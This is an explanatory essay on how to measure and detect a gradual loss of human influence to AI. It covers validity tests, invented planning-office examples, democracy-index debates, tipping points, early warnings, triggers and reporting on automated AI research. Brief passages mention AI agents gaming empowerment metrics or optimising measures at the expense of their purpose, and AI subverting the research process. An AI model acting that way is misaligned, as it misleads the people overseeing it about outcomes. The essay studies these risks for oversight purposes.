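People can easily mistake AI's share of songs, conversations or draft decisions for a measure of lost human influence. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or democracy directly either. They assess a measure's construct validity, which is how well it measures the intended concept.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to test a measure when there is no fully adequate standard to compare it with. One of its examples is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and tried a column of mercury because it roughly agreed with those judgments. It proved more consistent than touch, and physicists eventually worked out why. People now trust the thermometer even when the room feels warmer than the reading. Researchers studying human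 influence have people's impressions and some numbers, and still need to find out which of them agree.

A measure can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score. The share of automated conversations could therefore be a good measure of delegation but a bad measure of influence. The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main ways a measure can fail: it can leave out part of the concept, or it can change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The override rate fails in both ways, because it leaves out options that the AI never offered and falls when the AI gets more accurate.

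Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend writing down an exact definition of a concept before choosing how to measure it. For the planning office, "human influence" could be defined as "the number of decisions that would change if the council changed its policy". Researchers would then design a test, such as planting reports that follow the old policy. Residents who know no statistics could still object that the definition ignores people who can't vote for the council.

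### Five tests

| Question | How to check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the indicator cover the concept? | List the ways people influence an outcome, and mark those that would move the indicator | Most of the list is unmarked |
| Does it agree with other measures? | Compare it with a measure that uses a different method | Little or no correlation |
| Does it stay apart from adoption? | Compare it with the number of people using AI | It follows adoption more closely than it follows other measures of influence |
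| Does it differ between known cases? | Apply it to places where people clearly have more or less influence | The results are the same |
| Does it predict loss of control? | Record it now, and check later whether people can still change outcomes | No relationship |

No single indicator covers human influence, because the concept is so broad. Kulveit and colleagues define it to include both explicit and implicit influence over the economy, culture and the state.

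Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that they are valid if they share a method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives an example from the 1930s, in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably rating how much they liked one another. Anthropic's automation and autonomy labels could have a similar problem, since Claude assigns both.

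Researchers often set a minimum correlation in advance. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), for example, required a correlation of at least 0.30 between its test and established tests of the same or related concepts. But low agreement doesn't always mean a measure is invalid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) treats the Apgar score for newborn babies as an exception because it combines signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that needn't rise and fall together. People's influence over their government and their influence over their culture might not rise and fall together either.

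A measure can also correlate too strongly with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The social intelligence test therefore failed to show that social intelligence was a separate ability. Suppose an index of lost influence correlates at 0.35 with the share of planted errors that officers miss, but at 0.80 with the number of staff who use AI. The index would pass the agreement test even though it mainly measures AI adoption.

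Cronbach and Meehl give an example of checking a measure against known cases, using a questionnaire about attitudes to the church. If churchgoers and other people had scored the same, the questionnaire's validity would have been in serious doubt. Scores that separated the two groups perfectly would also have been suspicious, because some people go to church without much enthusiasm.

Prediction is the hardest test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, so there is no obvious event to predict. In the worst case, the loss would be irreversible by the time anyone confirmed the prediction. Researchers can test predictions on smaller institutions instead. They could record an indicator in many planning offices, wait for their councils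 to change policy, and count how many decisions follow the new policy. About 47 offices would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, the minimum that *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* set for predicting later results.

### When delegation gives people more power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone had AI write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily lose anything important, and many would be glad of the help.

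For a stronger version of the objection, suppose a tenants' association with no programmers has AI write software that compares rent rises with the city's repair records. The tenants use it to show that landlords broke the rules in 40 buildings, and the city makes the landlords pay. Automation share, override rate and withdrawal loss would all look alarming, because AI wrote all the code, nobody overruled it, and the tenants couldn't have done the work without it. Yet the tenants changed an outcome that had been out of their reach. If most people used AI this way, these indicators would get worse as human influence grew, and a government that tried to improve them would take power away from people.

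A reader of the post similarly points out that a piano lets a composer write music they could never sing. The case for worrying about AI therefore can't rest on how much work people give it. The post suggests four other kinds of evidence.

Interviews could establish what the tenants wanted, whether they got it, and what they would have done without AI. But people can't describe options they never saw, and they may have reasons to hide what they know, like the employees who concealed the time AI saved them.

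Researchers could also test how well people predict what a system will do. This is a reasonable check on understanding, but it doesn't measure influence, since a bus passenger can predict the route perfectly and have no say in it. A low score isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because useful advice is often surprising. Scores also need a correction for guessing. If an AI recommends approving 90% of applications, an officer who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything.

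Sahoo argues that asking people whether they feel disempowered fails for culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge the change. Listeners whose taste had slowly adapted to an AI's recommendations would say they were getting what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues add that people can act effectively on values that someone manipulated them into holding, so even a correct sense of being effective doesn't show that they are empowered.

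Finally, researchers can send reviewers examples they should reject. Another reader of the post replies that such tests focus on failures that are easy to anticipate and miss institutional reasons for inaction, such as fear of legal liability. An officer might catch an error that a manager then ignores. If officers catch 90% of errors but the office corrects only half of those in time, only 45% of all errors are corrected in time. The test should therefore follow each planted error until someone corrects it or the office has to withdraw it.

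### Two offices that look the same

Alder and Birch are two invented planning offices that each decide 100 applications a month and draft 80 of the decisions with AI. Alder's officers catch nine of ten planted errors and can work without the tool, while Birch's officers catch only two and can't work without it. Ten errors are usually too few to compare two offices, but this difference is large enough that the 95% intervals for the catch rates don't overlap (60–98% for Alder and 6–51% for Birch).

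Suppose the officers catch errors at the same rates and override 1% of correct drafts. At first, both offices use a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. Alder's officers then report the tool's mistakes to the supplier, who reduces the error rate of Alder's version to 2%.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | 80% | 80% | No |
| Override rate at first | 9.9% | 2.9% | Yes |
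| Override rate after Alder's tool improves | 2.8% | 2.9% | No |
| Decisions missed in a month without AI | 5 | 60 | Yes |

The override rate stopped distinguishing the offices because Alder's officers did their job well. A year later, both councils vote for more flats. The new policy should change 20 decisions in each town, but it changes 18 in Alder and two in Birch. The next table gives the results of all five tests.

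| Test | Automation share | Override rate | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers influence | No | Partly | Partly |
| Agrees with the planted-error test | No | Only if the tools are equally accurate | Yes |
| Stays apart from adoption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differs between Alder and Birch | No | Only if the tools are equally accurate | Yes |
| Predicts how many decisions follow the new policy | No | Only if the tools are equally accurate | Yes, but two offices prove little |

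Withdrawal loss does best, but it doesn't measure the council's influence, as a third office, Cedar, would show. Cedar's officers can't manage without the tool either, and would miss 60 decisions. But they told the tool about the new policy and check every draft, so 18 of their 20 decisions change. Withdrawal loss groups Cedar with Birch, although Cedar's council has as much influence as Alder's. The measure is valid for dependence, since Cedar would have a problem if its supplier went bankrupt. To measure the council's influence, the offices would need to plant reports that follow the old policy, or count how many decisions change after a vote.

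### The dispute over democracy indices

Political scientists have long argued about how to measure a slow loss of influence. Two well-known sets of ratings, from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) and the nonprofit Freedom House, rely heavily on expert judgment, and both show democracy declining around the world since the early 2010s or earlier. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for the same decline using facts that require little judgment, and found almost none. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed.

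They considered two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become stricter or gloomier as news coverage of democratic decline increased, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture. They thought expert bias explained at least part of the gap, because leaders who had got better at subtle manipulation should have been winning more elections.

Members of the V-Dem project, including Knutsen and Marquardt, disagreed in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that Little and Meng's indicators mostly cover elections, whereas the clearest declines were in areas such as free expression and the treatment of civil society. An objective measure can also be badly biased. For example, anyone can check whether a country has "Democratic" in its name, but that measure would classify North Korea as a democracy. Knutsen and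 colleagues also found that fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their earlier ratings on any of the questions examined, and that the changes didn't systematically make the ratings more pessimistic.

Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that nobody had disputed their finding about elections, and that none of the checks directly tested whether experts' standards had shifted together over time. They also stressed that they never meant their summary index to be a democracy score for individual countries.

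In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues trained a statistical model on data from before 2000 to predict V-Dem's expert ratings of democracy from 26 observable facts, then applied it to later years. Between 2012 and 2022, the average expert rating fell by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's prediction fell by only 0.011, and not until after 2017. This suggests that democracy did decline, but by less than the expert ratings indicate, unless leaders had found ways to weaken it that the 26 facts miss.

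*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) has since tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of their own country. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked a random half about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. Those experts rated their country's democratic trend 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 than the other half did, which was not a statistically significant difference. They also rated the trend in local restaurants 0.08 lower, which was significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism probably doesn't drive the ratings. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 95% interval for democracy runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. Asking one survey question is also a weak way to simulate the effect of years of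 bad news.

Measures of AI's effect on human influence could go wrong in both ways. Simple facts might show no change, because councillors would still vote and sign decisions after they had stopped affecting what was decided. Expert ratings might fall because of alarming headlines about AI. Researchers should therefore collect both kinds of data and check whether the experts' standards have changed.

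Having new raters judge old cases can reveal whether rating standards have changed. Suppose experts in 2026 rate residents' influence over 50 councils at an average of 60 out of 100, and experts in 2030 rate it at 45. The 2030 experts also rate the 2026 files, with the dates removed, and give them an average of 50. Ten points of the 15-point drop come from stricter standards, and five from a change in the councils. V-Dem uses a related method, asking new experts to rate selected years back to 1900.

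### When a measure becomes a target

Donald Campbell, Fiske's co-author, later warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Knutsen and colleagues give an example from elections. People who invent vote counts tend to favour certain digits, so researchers can check results for unnatural patterns. Once officials know about the test, they can choose the digits at random.

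An override rate would be even easier to fake. If a regulator required at least 5%, Birch could raise its rate from 2.9% to 5% by making trivial changes to 21 correct drafts in every 1,000, without catching any more errors. An office could prepare for withdrawal tests by keeping two officers in practice while the others lost the ability to write reports. Planted errors are harder to game if staff can't tell them from real ones, so the office should keep changing what they look like.

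AI systems can also pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that models can improve speed or token counts without improving people's skills. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* cautions that formal measures of empowerment may be unsuitable goals for an AI agent. An agent could raise some of them by giving people hundreds of options they don't want.

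Measuring can also have good effects. For example, planted errors can make officers more careful. Wallach and colleagues count a measure's consequences as part of the evidence about its validity, which is a good reason to repeat the validity tests after a regulator adopts the measure.

### Who holds the data

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on usage data, because AI companies hold the records. Another team could repeat the study by Sharma and colleagues on other data, but couldn't check the same conversations without Anthropic's permission.

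Companies can also choose what to publish. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent indicators and none of them has really changed. At the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement:

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

A company that published only that indicator could mislead people without reporting a false number. It could avoid this by announcing in advance which indicators it will publish and releasing all of them whatever the results.

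Even full access to a company's records wouldn't be enough to test whether a measure is valid. The supplier of Birch's tool can see that officers accept its drafts, but not that they miss eight of ten planted errors. The office knows about the errors but may not have the conversation logs. When a council buys the tool, it could require the supplier to give it a copy of the logs. It could then let independent researchers compare the logs with the error results.

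### How much influence people had before AI

A reader of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* asks whether a typical person today is empowered by their society at all. This matters because a loss of influence is the difference between past and present levels, and researchers know neither very well. Suppose a change in a council's policy now alters 12 out of 20 planning decisions. The council has lost a third of its influence if the same change would have altered 18 decisions before AI, but its influence has doubled if the change would have altered only six.

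*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on institutions serving people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, much of the later reasoning needs another look. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* describes the present world as highly dysfunctional, citing corruption, coercion and inequality, and predicts that AI will make these problems worse. The best-studied figures don't settle how well institutions serve people, since political scientists still disagree about how much influence middle-income Americans had over policy in the 1980s and 1990s.

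Some of the missing baseline can be recovered. A council could take a policy change from 2015, count how many decisions followed it within a year, and compare the result with a similar change today. Offices that still don't use AI would help show what else has changed since 2015. But archives rarely record what residents wanted but never asked for, and nobody can now test the unaided skills of officers who have retired.

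A single figure for past influence would also not show who had it. Suppose homeowners' wishes used to change 30 decisions a year and tenants' wishes changed 2. After AI arrives, the numbers are 20 and 8. The total has fallen from 32 to 28, but tenants have four times as much influence.

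## Detecting slow change early enough to act

A valid measure of human influence is of little use if it reveals a loss only after people can no longer reverse it. The change continues during the time it takes surveys to detect it, agencies to publish the results, and governments to respond.

### Growth against delay

Suppose AI settles 2% of a country's planning decisions without any meaningful human review, and the share doubles every year. A survey estimates the share with a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference between two surveys has a standard error of √2, or 1.41 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 5% significance level, the rise has to be 2.8 times that:

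2.8 × 1.41 = 4.0 points

The share therefore has to reach about 6%, which takes log₂(6/2), or 1.6 years. After one year it has doubled to 4%, but the survey has only a 29% chance of showing a significant rise.

If the statistics agency takes another year to publish and the government takes two more to pass a law and put it into effect, the share doubles three more times:

6% × 2³ = 48%

If the share doubles every six months instead, it reaches 6% after about ten months and 24% by the time the agency publishes. It passes 50% about six months later, with the law still a year and a half away.

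In general, the level when the response takes effect equals the level at detection times 2^(delay / doubling time). The table shows how much each improvement would help.

| Change to the system | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Over 100% |
| Survey four times as many offices | 32% | Over 100% |
| Publish in one month instead of a year | 25% | Over 100% |
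| Respond in one year instead of two | 24% | 96% |
| All three | 8% | 18% |

A share can't exceed 100%, so growth would have to slow before reaching that point, and the higher figures mean only that the response comes too late. When the share doubles every year, publishing faster helps more than enlarging the sample, and it probably costs less.

More frequent surveys would also shorten the wait, but they create false alarms. An agency that compared 20 quarterly surveys with an earlier baseline would find one significant difference on average even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction divides the significance level by 20, which increases the rise needed for detection from 4.0 points to 5.5.

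### How quickly AI is improving

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. At the 3.6-month rate, time horizons would grow tenfold during a one-year publication delay and about a thousandfold in three years.

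The use of AI is growing much more slowly than its time horizons. At the past year's pace, the share of US businesses using AI would take nearly two years to double. No one has measured a doubling time for the loss of human influence. Time horizons may still serve as a leading indicator, because they show which tasks institutions could soon hand over to AI.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. Such errors could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even a 2.3-fold error equals only about four months of growth at the current rate. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if the people who timed the harder tasks were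 also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably can't explain the recent pace of growth, because the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025.

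*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to AI performance on real work, citing data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

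The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The extrapolations rely on a separate index of AI capabilities, which may not suit the purpose. Some real tasks may also be impossible, and if more than a fifth are, no AI could reach 80% success at any task length. But Naam is right that a regulator who wants to know how much time is left needs data from real workplaces as well as from benchmarks.

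### Tipping points

A trend may also speed up suddenly. A tipping point is a level beyond which a change sustains itself, so removing the original cause no longer reverses it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI could push a society's shared knowledge past a tipping point.

The paper's model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as how much risk an investor can afford. Good decisions need both. People acquire the two together, and some of what they learn reaches everyone else. MIT's summary gives the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug. The programmer benefits mainly from the repair, but a write-up on a public forum helps others for years.

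An AI that gives good advice about particular situations gives people less reason to learn for themselves. They then contribute less to general knowledge, which goes out of date unless people renew it. As general knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to learn, because knowledge of a particular case is less useful to someone who doesn't understand the field. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears and the AI's advice becomes useless.

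A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a profession's shared knowledge is scored out of 100, and a tenth of it goes out of date each year. People add 8 points a year while the score is at least 50, but only 2 when it is lower, because learning is then so unrewarding. Without AI, the score settles at 80, where people add 8 points a year and 8 go out of date.

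| Effect of AI on contributions | Points added per year at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Stays at 80 |
| Cuts them by a quarter | 6 | Settles at 60 |
| Cuts them by half | 4 | Falls below 50 in year 14, then heads for 10 |

In the last case, the score is 54 in year 10, and removing the AI then would let the score return to 80. If people waited until year 15, the score would be 45 and would keep falling towards 20, because they would add only 2 points a year even without AI. The trend would also be falsely reassuring, because the yearly fall shrinks from 4 points in the first year to 1 point in year 14, and the decline seems to be ending just as the score crosses the threshold.

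The outcome therefore depends on how sharply people cut back their effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper doesn't estimate this. The quantity to measure is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people reduce their effort when AI becomes 1% more accurate. It probably varies between professions. For example, doctors who must keep up their training may reduce their effort less than amateur investors.

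The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. According to research that Kallel and El Louadi cite, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, where it would still exist but outsiders couldn't learn from it. People might also use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the results, which could add to general knowledge.

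Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. According to MIT's summary, AI-generated knowledge would make a collapse less likely, but public knowledge would still erode unless the effect was very strong. The objection becomes more important as AI does more research.

In the model, people are best off when AI is only moderately accurate. The MIT summary describes a policy that would pause agentic AI until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it would deny people good advice based on a model that nobody has fitted to data. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, are a safer choice because they help in the model whether or not a collapse is near.

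### Warning signs borrowed from ecology

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, even when they don't know where that point is. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes the main sign, critical slowing down. As a system loses stability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of one disturbance are still present when the next arrives, so they accumulate and the system varies more.

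Suppose random events add to or reduce a planning office's backlog each month, with a standard deviation s of five applications. If a fraction r of any disturbance remains a month later, the backlog's standard deviation is

s / √(1 − r²)

This gives 5.8 applications if half of each disturbance remains (r = 0.5) and 11.5 if nine-tenths remains (r = 0.9). In an office that is losing its ability to cope, the backlog might therefore fluctuate more before its average size grows.

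To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in r from 0.5 to 0.9, an analyst would need about 46 months of data before the rise and 46 after it, by a standard approximation. That is nearly eight years, longer than the whole delay in the survey example.

The signs can also fail. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that systems can tip with no detectable warning, that warnings can come before changes that aren't catastrophic, and that some kinds of noise look like slower recovery. In the example of shared knowledge, the score recovers from small disturbances at the same rate right up to the threshold, so its recovery rate gives no warning. If interest rates became more volatile, developers would submit applications less evenly, and the backlog would vary more, causing a false alarm even though the office was coping well.

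*Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) finds these signs of limited use when outside pressure on a system changes rapidly, as it may with the spread of AI. It proposes an alternative and tests it on a model of an Atlantic Ocean current. That method requires knowing how the system works and how the pressure will change, and nobody has a comparable model of a government or a culture.

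*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that a warning's quality can be judged only for a fixed period ahead, and only against the costs and benefits of acting on it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 councils will lose control of their planning decisions within three years. A warning sign flags 16 of them, but also 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 warnings, or 14%, are correct. Acting on every warning would still be worthwhile if preventing one loss of control were worth more than about seven times the cost of intervening in one council.

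If an action requires little money or effort, it makes sense to take it everywhere without waiting for a warning. For instance, an office could have a few officers regularly write reports without AI to keep up the skill. Early warnings are most useful for decisions where a mistake either way would do a lot of harm, such as whether to ban a tool.

### Dashboards and composite indices

*Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, alongside recent news. A dashboard like this lets readers see which indicators are changing. Governments may prefer a composite index, which combines the indicators into one score, because a single number is easier to follow and to write into a rule.

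The weights in a composite score can determine whether it rises or falls. Suppose a town finds that, over two years, the share of planted errors its officers catch falls from 70% to 50%, while the share of residents who can understand a planning file with AI's help rises from 40% to 55%.

| Weight on errors caught | Weight on residents' understanding | Index at first | Index two years later | Change |
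|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 58 | 52 | −6 |
| 50% | 50% | 55 | 52.5 | −2.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| 30% | 70% | 49 | 53.5 | +4.5 |

The index rises if the weight on errors caught is below 43%. No statistical test can show which weights are right, because the choice depends on how much officers' vigilance matters compared with residents' understanding. A town that chose the weights after seeing the data could report either a rise or a fall.

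For physical systems, *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) treats slower recovery, more extreme fluctuations and a loss of spatial order as different kinds of evidence about a transition, and advises against merging them into a single measure of how close the transition is.

But averaging is useful when several indicators measure the same thing. If four independent surveys each estimate the share of unreviewed decisions with a standard error of one point, their average has a standard error of half a point. In the earlier example, this would be equivalent to surveying four times as many offices, so the law would take effect at 32% instead of 48%. An agency could average measures of the same quantity and report different quantities separately. If it also wants an overall index, it should fix the weights in advance and show the results under other plausible weights.

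### Fixing a trigger in advance

A trigger is a level of an indicator at which someone has promised to act. Setting it in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and gives people time to prepare. To find the right level, they can work backwards from the most they would tolerate:

trigger = tolerable level / 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose a country wants to keep the share of planning decisions that go unreviewed below 20%. If the share doubles every year, and it takes three years to publish and respond, the country has to set its trigger for action at 20/8, or 2.5%. A survey with a standard error of one percentage point can't reliably distinguish that from the starting level of 2%. If the government drafted the rules beforehand, so that publication took one month and the response six, the trigger could be about 13%. Preparation would therefore do more to make the trigger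 usable than a better survey could.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The level would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. The town's five-member planning committee would need at least three human members, and the rule would also have to cover whoever prepares the agenda.

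They also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That requires people with the necessary expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and working procedures for people to deliberate. Suppose the planning office needs ten officers who can work unaided, and each officer can train one recruit every two years.

| Officers who can still work unaided | Time to get back to ten |
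|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years |
| 4 | 4 years |
| 2 | 6 years |
| 1 | 8 years |
| 0 | Impossible without outside help |

Responding takes longer as the skill disappears, so a trigger that assumes a two-year response would be too high by the time only four officers were left. An office could instead base its trigger on the number of trained officers and act before that number falls below five.

### Why nobody has agreed on a level

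AI companies have set some thresholds, mainly for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found that those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold. Setting a threshold in advance therefore doesn't prevent disagreement about whether a company has reached it. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed. In that time, METR's measure of time horizons would have roughly doubled.

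Measures of people's part in AI research don't have even disputed thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much their staff use AI agents and how often people intervene, but that neither company has proposed a level of those figures at which it would limit its work. Other proposals would cap the computing power used for capabilities research, or require a delay before a company uses a new model in its own AI research. These could slow development, but a company could comply with them while its staff understood less and less. Comprehension audits would provide a rule for stopping based on how much staff understand.

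A precise trigger may not match the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One respondent, discussing the fear of runaway progress, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that risk. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be precise, but a company with excellent review could exceed it safely, and a company could be unsafe while staying below it if it did no review.

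Nobody knows how much influence people can lose before they can't get it back. Without data on past losses and recoveries, any threshold for action is partly a guess. Companies and governments also disagree about how harmful it would be to act too early, which could deprive people of useful tools. They could still agree on triggers for modest steps. Crossing a low threshold might require only more frequent measurement and an independent check, while restrictions would apply only at a higher one.

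### Who should report, and who gets to look

Chan and colleagues divide the work of tracking AI research among companies, governments and third parties such as nonprofit research organisations. This work includes far more than human review.

| Who | What they should do | Where they could start |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Track how much AI does, how it affects oversight, and whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research | Evaluations, staff surveys, headcount and use of computing power |
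| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, possibly combined across the industry | AI's part in major decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, and the division of spending and computing power |
| Third parties | Make estimates from public sources, and build tools and surveys | Headcount and use of computing power |

Companies might share data they would never publish if reporting were confidential. Governments would need each company's figures, even if they published only the industry average, because an average may hide a company that relies on AI much more than the others. For example, if AI makes 10% of major decisions at four companies and 80% at a fifth, the average is 24%.

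Outside evaluators have now had substantial access to at least one company. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and could say when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

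That concern is real because publishing a faster research method could speed up the change METR was trying to measure. Naam still calls the redactions irresponsible, because outsiders can't check the conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially valuable. Anthropic could let another independent team examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules.

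### Would people push back?

The survey example assumes that nothing slows the trend until a government responds. Jedlička (2026) thinks this kind of assumption makes gradual disempowerment implausible, and in *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse while neglecting feedback that would hold it back. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

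Opposition to AI could be stronger than opposition to earlier machines because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise. People may also resist because they feel AI is taking away their freedom to choose, even if they keep their jobs. A loss of influence in one country might not spread to others with stronger labour laws or tighter state control.

Jedlička argues that people could start to resist before AI is capable of replacing them, because they act on what they expect. The "social singularity" in the paper's title is a sudden social change that people bring about because they anticipate a technological one. On this view, a prediction of disempowerment could alarm enough people to keep it from coming true.

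Early warnings are harder to evaluate when people act on them. If an indicator rises and public protest reverses the trend, the warning will look like a false alarm even though it worked. Researchers would need to compare places where people acted on a warning with similar places where they didn't.

The usual reply is that people may lose the means of correction first. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If all ten planning officers walked out today, they could stop all 100 of the month's applications. If the council later let the AI send 90 of its reports straight to the committee, the same strike would hold up only ten. Votes and protests similarly depend on governments needing their citizens' cooperation. Boudreaux adds, in RAND's interview, that losing control might feel like a convenience or a relief, in which case people would have little reason to protest while they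 still had leverage.

Jedlička's historical argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence seem unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance will come early enough or succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that corrected earlier mistakes may not be as lucky with AI more intelligent than people.

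Resistance could also come without much warning. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and notes that revolutions have often surprised even their participants. A lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that people are content.

Researchers could track how often resistance to the use of AI succeeds. Suppose that in one year there are 100 disputes, such as strikes, appeals and campaigns, and 40 lead to a change within six months. Four years later there are 200 disputes, but only 30 succeed, so the success rate has fallen from 40% to 15%. Some of the fall could come from people taking on harder cases, so researchers should compare similar disputes, such as appeals against the same kind of planning decision.
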